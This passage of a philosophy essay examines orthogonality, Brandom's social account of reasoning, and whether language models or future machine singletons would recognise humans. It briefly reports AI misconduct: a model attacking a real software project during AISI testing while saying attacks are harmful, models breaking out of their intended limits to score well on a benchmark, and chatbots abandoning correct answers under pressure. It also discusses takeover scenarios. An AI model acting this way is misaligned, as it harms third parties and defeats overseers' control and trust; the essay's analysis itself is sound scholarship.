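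This argument fails as an account of what an agent wants, as it would for money. Armstrong notes that an AI accumulating power would stop if it found a better way to its goal. But Le mentions another argument, which does not depend on what anyone wants. A mind that neglected its own intelligence would probably lose to minds that did not.

The writer lumpenspace developed this argument in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 LessWrong essay that draws heavily on Land. The essay grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist among all possible minds, and that a machine could understand human morality perfectly and not care about it. It disputes what lumpenspace calls empirical orthogonality, the claim that silly goals are likely to survive when real machines go through training, alter themselves and compete.

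The main argument is that a machine devoted to making paperclips is at a disadvantage. The concept of a paperclip comes from human office life, so as the machine's physics improves, it has to keep working out what the word refers to in its new description of the world. It also has to refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that simply values becoming more capable has to do neither, and lumpenspace expects it to win in the end. The argument also appeals to human history for some support. Our ancestors' drives for status and exploration have led us to rockets and abstract mathematics, which suggests that goals broaden as minds grow.

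Even a small disadvantage could matter, given enough time. Suppose the paperclip-maker's resources grow by 9.9 per cent a year and its rival's by 10 per cent. If they start with equal resources, the rival's lead will grow without limit. But if the paperclip-maker starts with ten times as much, the rival will need about 2,500 years to catch up, and the paperclip-maker is unlikely to leave it alone for that long.

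The essay calls this danger "the real crux". A machine with a silly goal might need to win only once, because it could then suppress every competitor. Lumpenspace replies that such a singleton would still have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, which takes a great deal of intelligence. That is true, but a paperclip-maker would want that intelligence anyway, as a means of making paperclips. Without rivals, nothing would favour a machine that valued intelligence for its own sake, unless the paperclip-maker's copies began to drift and compete. The essay itself lists a singleton that locks in a thin goal early as one outcome that would count against its view.

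Competition also probably does not always reward more intelligence. A commenter on the essay pointed to ants, which succeed because they fit their surroundings closely, and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-changing programs might beat very clever ones. The reply was that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. This is a good answer about ants, but thinking uses time and energy, and a competitor that is just clever enough may beat one that thinks more than is useful.

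No conclusion about competition would refute the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom and Armstrong make a claim about which minds are possible, and lumpenspace accepts it. The dispute is about which minds to expect. The essay gives a reason to doubt that the first powerful machine would keep its goal forever, but much less reason to think that the goal would change before the machine had done something terrible.

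### What Negarestani can say to Land

If Land is right about where this development leads, our successor will be neither social nor friendly. It may talk to others when that helps it grow, but it will not owe them reasons. Lumpenspace says outright that it need not love humans, and that a real superintelligence might not care whether we survive. The successor's goal would not be arbitrary, since every other intelligence would arrive at the same one. But it would not care about human values, and it would treat an argument for limiting its own growth as an obstacle.

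Negarestani argues against people he calls greedy sceptics, who use reason to argue that reason can't be trusted. Le answers that Land is not one of them, because Land accepts that people can learn things by exchanging reasons and denies only that this is the sole or the best way. Le seems right about this. In any case, Negarestani's charge of self-contradiction applies only to someone who argues, so it doesn't apply to a machine that improves itself without arguing for anything.

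Negarestani's view of extinction offers a more useful reply. He grants that all life will end one day, but denies that this determines what thinkers should value. Similarly, even if machines that value only intelligence will out-compete all the others, it does not follow that they ought to, or that anyone should help them. This answers people who welcome Land's successor, but it gives people who merely expect it no reason to think it won't arrive.

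Negarestani can also ask what "more intelligence" means. Müller and Cannon, and also Häggström, quote a definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. One machine may do better in the laboratory and another on the battlefield, so judging which is more intelligent overall requires deciding how much each environment counts. A machine that wanted only to become more intelligent would face this decision whenever it redesigned itself. It could not decide by choosing the more intelligent option, because it would not yet know which option that was. It would need norms to make the decision, and Negarestani holds that true intelligence has to determine its own norms.

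Land could answer that whatever survives competition was the more intelligent. But then "intelligence" means only success at surviving, and the ants are again candidates for high intelligence. If he means more than that, he needs a standard, and each standard gives a different stopping place, so he loses the single one he claimed. Negarestani would still have to show that a machine could get a standard only from other minds. The machine might just pick one at random and never reconsider it, and it would then pursue test scores as the paperclip-maker pursues paperclips.

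## Whether language models take part in giving reasons

Kanzi learned to argue from two companions, Sue and Matata, who already knew how. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, had no such companions. Engineers train them to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, then adjust them with feedback on their answers. The models can still defend a claim, find a gap in someone else's argument and take back an answer when a user objects. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that, until these models existed, anything that spoke and reasoned could be held to account for what it said.

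Language models are an imperfect test of the social account because, unlike the Crusoe who has been alone since birth, they learned nearly everything from people. Most of that learning came from text by people, such as novelists and forum users, who got no reply from the model. If a model reasons, that is compatible with the claim that nobody learns to reason alone, but it would count against the claim that a reasoner must recognise others and be recognised by them, unless the model's dealings with its trainers and users already amount to such recognition.

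### What Brandom asked of a talking machine

In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, a lecture given well before chatbots of this kind existed, Brandom (2007) asked what a creature must do to count as saying something. He took the central claim of AI research to be that an algorithm could build this ability out of simpler ones that don't require language.

Brandom was willing to treat talking as the test of sapience, but he doubted the claim because of what changing one's mind involves. When Ada switches on her fridge, every electron in the universe acquires the property of existing while her fridge is on, to use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example. Ada rightly ignores this, though in other cases an equally remote connection might matter. Brandom argued that a creature without language cannot even notice most of these properties, so it cannot have learned beforehand which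 to ignore.

A language model runs by adding and multiplying numbers, and none of those steps uses a language. It also handles questions about fridges and electrons fairly well. So if a model really says things, language can be built from simpler abilities, and Brandom was wrong to doubt it. To keep the doubt, he would have to find something that a speaker does and a model doesn't.

*A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI*, a 2018 paper about programs that learn from rewards, follows Brandom in ranking three kinds of beings. Simple performers, like the rusty gate, only respond to things in a regular way. Rational beings give and ask for reasons. Logical beings can also use words such as "if" and "not" to talk about their own reasoning. Language models fit this ranking badly because they use "if" and "not" as fluently as a logical being would, yet their critics put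 them on the lowest level with the gate.

### Moves that only people score

Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, is one of those critics. In *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), he argues that a model supplies possible moves in a conversation and that people decide what the moves are worth. On his account, only people judge whether an answer is correct, only they are responsible for what happens when someone acts on it, and an answer that nobody takes up has no standing. He concludes that a model that invents a fact has not broken a commitment, because it never had one.

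A Canadian case fits this description. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a bereaved customer that they could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's rules did not allow. The customer took the airline to a tribunal, where Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

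Fenoglio says that to undertake a commitment, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge what it says, impose sanctions on it and withdraw its entitlements, and it must bear the consequences when they do. He calls this criterion positional rather than behavioural, and he accepts that no benchmark could show that a model met it. In his view, making a model more capable only makes people more likely to forget that it has no position in such a practice.

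Fenoglio may be right about how people treat models now, but he also says that models differ in kind from human speakers, which is harder to derive from Brandom. If others confer the standing of a speaker, a model cannot acquire it merely by becoming cleverer, but the same is true of a child. Fenoglio denies only that a machine could gain this standing on its own, and leaves open whether future institutions could confer it. This conclusion is more modest than his claim about a difference in kind suggests.

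His claim that people do all the scoring also needs defence. Suppose a model tells Ada that two of her claims about the paint conflict, and she agrees and withdraws one. Fenoglio would say that Ada gave the objection its force. But Ada also has to judge Ben's objections, and Brandom doesn't conclude from this that Ben merely produces sentences. The difference must be that Ben keeps score, and will remind her the next day of the claim she withdrew.

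In a talk summarised in the University of Zürich's *Exploring Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism* (2025), Bahareh Izadi argues that to take part in giving and asking for reasons, one must be able to recognise others as authorities who can hold one to account. She thinks language models can't do this, can't undertake commitments, and have no normative standing among speakers. Recognising others as authorities is at least an ability that someone could look for in a model.

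### Sapience without sentience

Ryan Simonelli, who spoke at the same conference, thinks Brandom's theory supports the opposite answer. His paper *Sapience without Sentience* appeared in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy* in April 2026. According to the University of Zürich summary of his talk, he starts from a strong form of inferentialism, the view that a word's meaning lies in the inferences people make with it. He argues that a learner can pick up those inferences from text alone, so a model that has mastered them has concepts even though it feels nothing. He calls such models sapient but non-sentient beings.

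"Red" is a hard case for this view, since part of knowing the word is being able to apply it by looking. But a person blind from birth can know that crimson things are red and that red paint is not green, and can correct a sighted friend who gets this wrong. It would be strange to say she has no concept of red. This example is a weaker reply to someone who doubts that a model has any concepts, because the blind person's other senses still connect her words with the world.

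If Simonelli is right, Negarestani's recipe is only one of several. Kanzi acquired inference last, whereas a model trained on text starts with it. Negarestani could accept this fairly easily, because he already expects some features of human minds to be accidental, and the order in which we acquire abilities might be one. He would find it harder to accept that a mind could get its concepts from people who never treated it as a speaker.

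Simonelli's view seems to set an easier test of commitment than Fenoglio's. The test would be whether a model draws the right consequences from what it says and gives up claims that turn out to conflict. A model could pass by responding well to correction, even if no one could make it suffer for a mistake.

Two other speakers thought more was necessary. Reto Gubelmann argued that a participant in norm-governed practices must be able to set its own goals and sometimes violate the norms, and that software might not be able to do this. Ulf Hlobil, who wrote a book on logic with Brandom, argued that an AI system cannot genuinely follow norms unless its nature sets a standard of well-being for it. Part of his argument was that AI is not subject to punishment.

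Hlobil's argument has some intuitive force, since a fine hurts someone who wanted the money, whereas it is hard to say what would harm a chatbot. But well-being is a large addition to Brandom's theory. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom imagines a community in which people may enter a hut only if they show a leaf from the right tree. The others may punish an offender by beating him with sticks or by barring him from the weekly festival. Barring him changes what he is entitled to do, whether or not it hurts him. If a hospital stops relying on a model's diagnoses because too many were wrong, the model has lost something like an entitlement, though it probably does not mind the loss.

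### Whether training is correction

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) focus more on which theory of meaning best describes language models than on whether the models are sapient. Many linguists explain the models with distributional semantics, which holds that a word's meaning comes from the words that tend to occur around it. Arai and Tsugawa think Brandom's theory describes them better because models produce language without first matching sentences to facts. They also prefer it because it explains meaning by norms of use, which lets them leave aside whether models have minds.

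They reject the rival view that a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it is true. They say this view would make models' output meaningless, which seems counterintuitive. That result would not trouble Fenoglio, who thinks the meaning comes from the reader. Even if we leave minds aside and base a theory on commitments, we still have to determine whether a model has any.

Arai and Tsugawa look for the norms partly in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Engineers then train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a number *r*, by making the following quantity as small as possible on average:

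loss = −ln σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(other answer)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 0, the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 2.13, so training pushes the reward model's scores towards the raters' choices. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it answered before.

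This resembles correction, but a rater's choice does not record what was wrong with the losing answer, which may have been false, rude or just too long. Emma's kick likewise left it unclear which rule John had broken. Some raters explain their choices, and companies write down principles for their models, but a number alone does not convey those explanations or principles.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, which appears to discuss his own article, sees a deeper difference between training a model and correcting a child. Adults who correct a child treat the child as having made a commitment and as answerable for it, whereas training only adjusts a model until its outputs match a pattern. Sambrotta thinks that people who credit models with understanding make the mistake Brandom calls "regularism", which is to believe that matching a pattern is all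 there is to following a rule. He calls a model's assertions "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but commit nobody to anything.

An engineer who adjusts a model need not think of it as answerable for anything. But parents correct babies long before the babies can answer for what they say, and on Brandom's account the parents are partly pretending at first. Sambrotta considers whether models are at a similar early stage. He replies that they respond to statistical norms about which words follow which, and not even partly to norms of inference. This looks like an empirical claim, and a hard one to maintain about a system that can find an error in an unfamiliar proof. He also holds that performance alone can never show that a model takes part in giving reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) nevertheless offers experiments as an illustration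 of his view. It is not obvious how bad performance could show that a model doesn't take part if good performance cannot show that it does.

Arai and Tsugawa then propose that truth, for a language model, is a kind of consensus that grows out of interaction and feedback. This departs from Brandom, who denied that a unanimous vote for 5 would make 5 the sum of 57 and 68. They acknowledge other tensions, such as that a model works with long lists of numbers rather than sentences, and ask for more empirical work.

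Brandom holds that meaning depends on inference and that inference depends on mutual recognition. Language models give some support to the first claim. They give much less to the second, and may even count against it. If a model could learn what follows from what just by reading, that would strengthen the first claim and weaken the second.

### Keeping to a claim

A model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" gives its user something to reason from, and usually adjusts the answer if the user corrects it. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton uses this example to ask whether the model has said anything. People agree on what the model does here but disagree about what it amounts to. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad considers one short answer from Claude about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and asks whether the model is bound by how it repairs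 or withdraws what it has said.

Within a single conversation, a model can do nearly everything that Ben's table of paint colours required. Suppose Ada asks for the melting point of copper and a model gives 1200 °C. When she objects, it apologises, gives 1085 °C and corrects a calculation that depended on the first figure. The next day, Ben asks the model the same question and gets 1200 °C again.

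Eppler and Heil, in a set of slides, say that by Brandom's standard a language model keeps no score and doesn't remember its commitments, because a conversation doesn't change its parameters (the numbers set during training). They consider the objection that the model can look back over the conversation, but answer that a change in one concept ought to change others, and that nothing inside the model adjusts in this way.

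This puts too much weight on where a model stores its commitments. A forgetful person who writes promises in a notebook and checks it every morning is as bound by them as anyone else. It matters more whether Ben could mention Ada's correction and have it count. Some chatbots keep notes on earlier conversations with the same user, which would help Ada but not Ben. If the model made a claim to the public, as a newspaper does, a withdrawal that reached only one reader would be inadequate.

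Giving way to correction can't be enough for a model to count as taking part in giving reasons. Chatbots have sometimes dropped a right answer just because a user sounded doubtful. On Brandom's account, a speaker with a good claim may keep it until someone gives a reason against it, and a doubtful tone is not a reason. A model that gave up every claim under pressure would be no more committed to what it said than one that never gave up any.

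When a speaker sounds surer than the evidence allows, listeners build further conclusions on the claim. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom to explain why this is a fault in the text of language models. A reader may come away believing that an effect is large and the question settled, and the speaker will never have to answer for the conclusions that follow. A scientist who often overstated her claims would lose her colleagues' trust. A model that did so may lose users, and its makers may retrain it, but it is unclear whether either would make the model itself worse off.

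Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* takes its phrase for this in-between position from a post apparently by Peter Wolfendale. The phrase fits the copper case well, because the model's answers changed what Ada was entitled to believe and the model kept track of the consequences for as long as the conversation lasted. If recognition can come in degrees, as the gradual story about the first recognisers implies, there seems to be no strong reason to insist that a model has either all of a speaker's standing or none.

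### A convention among models

The exchanges discussed so far all had people on one side. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied exchanges between language models alone. They had groups of 24 to 200 agents, each running on a language model, play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a shared list, which had ten entries in the main experiments. Both gained points if the names matched; otherwise, both lost points and saw the other's choice. Each agent remembered only its own last few rounds, and its instructions did not mention a larger group.

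The groups still settled on a single name with all four models tested. They tended to prefer some names to others even when an agent choosing alone showed no preference. A few agents that always gave a different name could also get the rest of the group to adopt it.

This is good evidence that models can create a convention that nobody designed. The philosopher David Lewis described a convention, roughly, as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to match them. Driving on the right is an example, and the agents' name seems to be another, if the agents can be said to have expectations and preferences.

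A norm in Brandom's sense requires more than agreement on a name. An agent that gives the wrong name loses points, but nobody has to think it has done anything wrong, just as an animal that looks for berries in the wrong place only goes hungry. Agreement is also the only standard in the game, so a whole group that settles on one letter can't be mistaken about it, just as Blackburn's orchestra can't play the wrong tune.

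The convention would look more like a norm if a third agent gave up some of its own points to penalise an agent that broke it, excused newcomers, and accepted a penalty for breaking it itself. The groups that changed to the minority's name apparently did none of this, but they had no way to, because agents could only choose names. The experiment shows that models can reach agreement without holding one another to norms, not that they are incapable of doing so.

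Fenoglio has another reason to deny that such conventions are norms. He calls them stable patterns whose standing as norms still depends on people who oversee and evaluate the models. He thinks that if no person ever read the agents' messages, the messages would have effects but no meaning. This seems to me the weakest part of his view. Two villages that nobody else had heard of could have norms even if no outsider ever read their letters. He would say that the villagers keep score of each other and the models don't. He may be right, but then norms depend on whether anyone keeps score, not on whether a human reads the messages.

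### Saying that an attack would be harmful

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) bears more directly on the argument about goals, though it covers a single model. In it, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported on a model that had attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, the same model often said that attacking would be harmful.

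In Brandom's example, a person keeps quiet about gossip because repeating it would harm someone. The model could apparently supply the thought about harm, and the message gave it the other premise, that the target was real. A person reasoning this way would attack less often after learning that someone real would suffer, but the message made no such difference to the model. The model could state a reason against the attack without that reason much affecting whether it attacked.

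A less dramatic explanation is that the model may not have believed the message, since a tester can say that anything is real. Asking a model about harm also draws its attention to it, whereas harm may never come up while it is working on a task, just as a person rushing to meet a deadline may overlook something they would admit if asked. Or the model may have answered sincerely and acted against its answer, as people who sincerely believe that stealing is wrong sometimes steal. These explanations make it harder to say why the model attacked, but on any of them its answer was a poor guide to its conduct.

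A defender of the social account could say that the model had no commitments to break. Fenoglio takes a similar view of a different incident, from July 2026, in which models under evaluation broke out of their intended limits to do well on a benchmark. He regards this as a task that people delegated and failed to supervise, and for which they remain accountable. He would presumably treat the words "that would be harmful" as a move for people to score. This is consistent, but it means the social account doesn't apply to the model. The model would belong with the planners that get things done by prediction and search, and no argument about what reasoners must be like would make it safer.

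The defender could instead say that the model did commit itself and then broke its commitment. Brandom allows for this, since a thief who admits that theft is wrong is still bound not to steal. The social account would then apply to the model, and people could properly criticise it by its own standards. But the defender would have to concede that a participant in giving reasons can state the right reason and act against it, so being open to criticism does not guarantee better conduct.

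Testers could learn more by asking the model about harm and then, in the same conversation, reminding it of its answer when it begins to plan an attack. If it stopped, they could check whether it also stopped on later occasions without a reminder. Fenoglio would not accept even a perfect record as proof of commitment, because he thinks no behaviour could prove that. The record would still be useful to anyone deciding whether to give the model access to their computers.

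## Whether recognition would extend to humans or rule out a singleton

A future machine might settle the dispute about language models by keeping to its claims, answering challenges and acting on the reasons it gives. But it might do this only with other machines. Farmers argue with one another about cattle but not with the cattle, and the machine might relate to humans in the same way.

Even if reasoning requires recognising some others, people have reasoned without recognising everyone, which gives some grounds for worry that artificial successors would not recognise humans. Slave-owners in the American South argued with one another in courts and legislatures, while the law barred enslaved people from testifying against white people. Aristotle worked out the first system of formal logic in a city that kept slaves.

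### Two communities with no link

Brandom says in the draft chapter on mutual recognition that recognition is ideally an equivalence relation. Such a relation, like being the same age, is symmetric and transitive, and it also holds between each individual and itself. It sorts individuals into classes but does not determine how many classes there are.

Suppose two machines, M1 and M2, recognise themselves and each other, and two people, Ada and Ben, do the same, but no machine recognises a person and no person recognises a machine. This case meets every condition of the formal structure, so the structure allows two closed communities as well as one.

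Mutual recognition between one machine and one human would be enough to join the two communities. If M1 and Ada recognise each other, then M2, which recognises M1, is committed to recognising Ada and, through her, Ben. Machines that had grown up among people, as Kanzi grew up with Sue and Matata, would have many such ties. This is an argument for a wider scope, because a community of machines could stay closed to humans only if its members had never recognised a person or had since stopped doing so.

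But the link creates only a commitment, which the machines may ignore. Some slave-owners freed people and afterwards dealt with them as neighbours, yet slavery survived. M2 might also decide that M1 was wrong about Ada, just as a person can think a friend is wrong about her parrot.

Whether M2 would be making a mistake depends on where a person's authority comes from, which Kant and Hegel disagree about. On Kant's view, machines that ignored Ada would be overlooking a standing she already has. On Hegel's, her standing comes from Ben and her other neighbours, so it is less clear that the machines would be making a mistake. Similarly, a couple who marry in one country are married there, but a court in another country that refuses to treat them as married may be applying its own law correctly.

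Brandom replies to Russon that every concept user is implicitly committed to including all the others. On that view, the machines would be wrong to exclude Ada. The reply also brings his position closer to Kant's, since Ada's use of concepts would then give her a claim on the machines before they had recognised her.

### Whether mastery defeats itself

Brandom's best argument for the wider scope is that authority without responsibility is incoherent. His lecture *The Allegory of Mastery* explains how someone could come to want such authority anyway. Brandom says every desire contains a further desire that it be satisfied simply because it is one's own. A creature that stakes its life on this further desire wants everything, including other creatures, to be whatever it wants them to be. Two such creatures cannot both succeed, so Hegel's master and servant had to fight.

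Brandom argues that the winner mistakes power for authority, and compares him to a celebrity who despises the public whose admiration made them famous.

A machine that claimed a right to rule us would need our recognition. That recognition would be worth having only if the machine treated us as fit to judge, so the machine would have to recognise us or give up its claim.

The machine could easily give up its claim to authority, though. It needs concrete to dam a river, but it doesn't need anyone to agree that it is permitted to. It could fully understand the difference between power and authority and be content with power.

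The argument has more force against a machine that demands obedience. Southern law punished enslaved people for crimes, which made sense only if they could understand a rule and choose to keep it. So the law treated them as bound by norms, yet gave them no say in what those norms were. Machines that gave people orders and blamed them for disobeying would be inconsistent in the same way, but machines that just put up a fence would not, because a fence works whether or not people can understand a rule.

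Machines in a society would also differ from Hegel's master because they would have equals, and could get recognition from others whose judgement they respected. Real slave-owners had equals too, which may be why it troubled them so little that recognition from their slaves was empty.

Hegel's master also misses what work teaches. The servant fetches and cooks the food, and so learns how the world resists what people want, while the master only enjoys the results. Brandom concludes that servants carry history forward and that masters are "evolutionary dead ends". A machine that ran its own mines and power stations would meet that resistance itself. If anyone lost their skills, it would probably be the people whom the machines kept in comfort.

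One detail of the lecture even favours the machine. Brandom says that by risking his life for an idea of himself, the winner makes that idea part of what he is, regardless of anyone else's attitude. A machine that would let itself be destroyed rather than give up paperclips might make paperclips part of what it is in the same way. Brandom's claim is hard to reconcile with the draft chapter, where he writes that no single individual's attitudes institute normative statuses.

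Brandom makes another argument in *Modernity and Language*, a lecture on what changed when people stopped accepting inherited authority just because it existed. He says that in modern societies, an institution is entitled to people's acquiescence only if someone can justify it to them. People under machine rule would then be owed reasons. But this describes a demand that modern people came to make, and machines need not inherit it. The argument also concerns authority, so a machine that relied on force could ignore it too.

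### What arguing commits a speaker to

In their theory of discourse ethics, the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas tried to derive a universal community from the act of arguing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* treats the theory as one of Habermas's three major projects, along with a theory of society and a theory of law and democracy.

The argument starts from what a speaker claims when arguing sincerely. If M1 says that damming the river is justified, it means that the claim would survive any good objection, whoever raised it, and not merely that the other machines will agree. So M1 has to suppose that nobody has suppressed a relevant argument and that nothing but the better argument has persuaded anyone. The encyclopedia article *Discourse ethics* lists these presuppositions together with a more demanding one, that everyone capable of speech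 and action may take part, with an equal right to raise new topics or express their needs.

Someone who breaks these rules while arguing undermines their own claim. Nobody could justify a dam by saying "We silenced everyone downstream, and so convinced ourselves that the dam was justified," though the sentence is not quite a contradiction. Apel and Habermas call this a performative self-contradiction, meaning that what a speaker says conflicts with what she must suppose in order to say it. Apel thought that the rules of argument gave morality an ultimate foundation, while Habermas claimed less for them. Habermas went on to hold that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences of everyone following it.

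This is a better argument than the one about mastery, because it applies even to machines that want nothing from us, as long as they want to be right about something. Truths about rivers are the same for humans and machines, so a machine has no reason to discount what Ada has noticed about the river just because she is human.

The machines need Ada's objection, but they might not need her to take part. If they could predict everything she would say about the dam, they could consider all of it without inviting her. Habermas would answer that nobody else can be trusted to say what Ada needs. That is often true of human officials, but it might not be true of a machine that had studied her for years.

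An opinion poll does not make anyone president, however, even if it predicts every vote, because it lacks the authority of the votes. In the same way, Ada's consent to the dam would have an authority that a forecast of it would lack, but only if she already had the standing of a voter. Heller and Fehér make a similar point about Habermas's theory, that anyone who devises a just procedure must presuppose symmetric reciprocity. If so, the procedure cannot persuade the machines to treat Ada as an equal.

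Rules for arguing also do not govern conduct outside the argument unless further argument shows that they do, as Habermas himself accepted. A chess player has to let her opponent move, but she need not lend him money after the game. Similarly, M1 might follow every rule of debate with Ada, lose, and still build the dam.

Habermas (1998) admits a related weakness. He writes that when moral commands lose the backing of religion, moral knowledge separates from moral motivation, and the idea of acting rightly separates from the idea of a good life. A believer who hoped for salvation had a motive to do what she knew was right. M1 could learn what is right from discourse ethics and still have no motive to do it.

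### Korsgaard on reasons that people share

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that reasons are public by nature, so one person's reasons can bind another. She took the idea from Wittgenstein's remarks on private language, and thought that if meaning cannot be private, reasons cannot be either.

In one of her examples, a student comes to a teacher's door and asks to talk. The teacher has a letter to finish and suggests three o'clock tomorrow. The student has a class then and suggests two. They look for a time that suits both, and each treats the other's reasons as more than facts to work around, so the student's class counts against three o'clock for the teacher too.

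Another example is meant to show that we cannot easily opt out. A stranger is tormenting you. You tell him to stop, and ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. Korsgaard argues that, besides disliking it, he would think his tormentor had a reason to stop, and that he himself was the source of that reason simply because he is someone. But you are someone too, so he has to admit that he has a reason to stop.

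If this works, Ada's need for the river would itself be a reason for the machines, whether or not they had any use for her.

A game of chess suggests why Korsgaard's argument may not work. Each player understands why the other wants to take her queen, but neither has any reason to help. Korsgaard needs reasons to be public in the sense that others must act on them, but an argument about meaning seems to show only that others can grasp them. Brandom's own account of preferences fits the chess example, since Ben does not inherit Ada's entitlement to want green paint. Blackburn also gave good grounds for doubting Korsgaard's starting point, that a lone person could not follow a rule.

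The question about the stranger also fails to move the paperclip-maker. If Ada asks how it would like someone to dismantle its factories, it can answer that this would be bad because there would be fewer paperclips. Its reason comes from the paperclips, and it need not think that it matters in itself. Ada makes no paperclips, so it can consistently see no reason to spare her house. Korsgaard would reply that it must value itself as an agent in order to value anything, but Enoch invented the shmagent to resist this kind of claim.

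### Being heard and being looked after

A machine that was obliged to answer humans' objections might still do them terrible harm. A government can hold an inquiry before building a motorway, hear every resident, reply to each objection in writing and still demolish their houses. It has recognised the residents in Brandom's sense, because it let them challenge its claims and accepted that it had to respond.

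Brandom recalls that Richard Cumberland, an English philosopher writing in 1672, based God's right to command on his benevolence towards those he commands. If Cumberland's condition applied to machines, they would have to wish us well to have authority over us. Hegel also thought that authority has conditions, but on Brandom's reading the condition is mutual recognition, which does not require kindness.

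Care can exist without recognition, too. People spend a good deal on their dogs' health without supposing that a dog can make a promise. Machines might care for us in the same way, and we might be healthier than ever but have no say in anything. Babies would do better under this arrangement than under discourse ethics, which lets those who can speak take part and leaves them to represent those who can't.

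Recognition still gives people some protection. If the machines treat Ada as someone who can make agreements, they owe her an explanation when they break one, and she can ask for compensation. They must also take her seriously when she says she does not want to be kept as a pet. But these protections last only as long as the machines care about being in the right. And even if Korsgaard persuaded them to count Ada's needs among their reasons, ten billion machines might have many needs of their own to weigh against hers.

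### Whose intelligence it is

The machines might have a more practical reason to listen, since people who leave others out of a discussion often get things wrong. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) mentions a study by Bina Agarwal of groups that managed community forests in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but some groups admitted only one member from each household, usually a man, and met when women were busy at home. Excluding women was unfair and made the groups worse at protecting the forests.

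Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the case to support the view, which they trace to the American philosopher John Dewey, that democracy is a form of social intelligence. On this view, solving a social problem includes deciding what to aim for, and people who live with the results have to be able to dissent. Machines that shut people out might therefore govern badly by their own standards. This consideration is weaker for machines than for the men in the forestry groups, because machines could watch the forest with sensors. Machines would also need our dissent only for problems they shared with us.

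The paper is mainly about how researchers define artificial general intelligence, and it distinguishes two kinds of individualism in those definitions. The first attributes intelligence to a single system rather than a group. The second measures intelligence by testing a system alone rather than among others. Most current tests are individualist in both respects. One proposed test is whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. The AI could hardly do that without customers, yet the test attributes the result entirely to the AI.

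Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), counts firms, academic communities and even humanity as a whole, not just individuals, as things that can be more or less intelligent. But he means that their members solve problems together, which ants in a colony do without recognising one another. He can accept that intelligence is often collective and still think, as he does, that it is only a means to whatever ends the collective has. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the instrumentality thesis, and suggest that we might instead want machines that can disagree with us about final goals.

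If a group can itself be intelligent, someone who fears "a superintelligence" may be picturing one mind when there are many. This affects what the social account can rule out.

### Four kinds of singleton

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, and four possible singletons test the social account. Whether the account rules out each one depends on whether it claims that nobody learns to reason alone (the developmental claim), that reasoning decays without company (the maintenance claim), or that there is no reasoning without others to hold the reasoner to norms (the constitutive claim). The constitutive claim has a mild form, which requires only that the reasoner had such company in the past, and a strict form, which requires that the others still be there.

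| Singleton | Developmental | Maintenance | Constitutive, mild | Constitutive, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World government of many reasoners | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Coordinated society of machines | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| One model in thousands of copies | Allowed if it learned from others | Allowed, but shared errors may persist | Allowed if others once held it to norms | Allowed only if the copies can hold one another to account |
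| AI that destroys or subdues the others | Allowed | Allowed, but its reasoning should get worse | Allowed | Not a reasoner unless it keeps or makes an equal |

A world government is the easy case, because its citizens can argue with one another and with their rulers, but it would have no neighbours. Bostrom notes that when a state adopts a ruinous policy, rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and better-run countries may inspire reformers. None of this could happen to a state that covered the world. A supporter of the maintenance claim might therefore expect a world government to reason less well over time, unless it kept a variety of societies within it, as Bostrom suggests a good one might. He also thinks that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanently stable. A government that controlled its citizens' minds would have fewer people able to correct it, and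 if its control were complete, it would in effect be a solitary mind.

A society of machines would be no harder to reconcile with the account. Bostrom describes one way it might form, through a moral code that requires its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough agents had adopted the code and could monitor one another, the rest would have a selfish reason to join. Members could criticise one another about what the code required. People might be unable to follow it, for instance if it required members to open their minds to inspection, and they would then be excluded from the society. On the social account, this society would be a model of mutual recognition, but it could be entirely indifferent to human values.

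### Ten thousand copies

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that about 10,000 agents, running simultaneously on an internal model, had solved a famous problem about fluid flow after exchanging 2.7 million messages. Quanta Magazine reported that a formal check in the programming language Lean had given mathematicians confidence in the result. The agents evidently worked together very well, but we can't tell from the number of messages whether any of them held another to what it had said.

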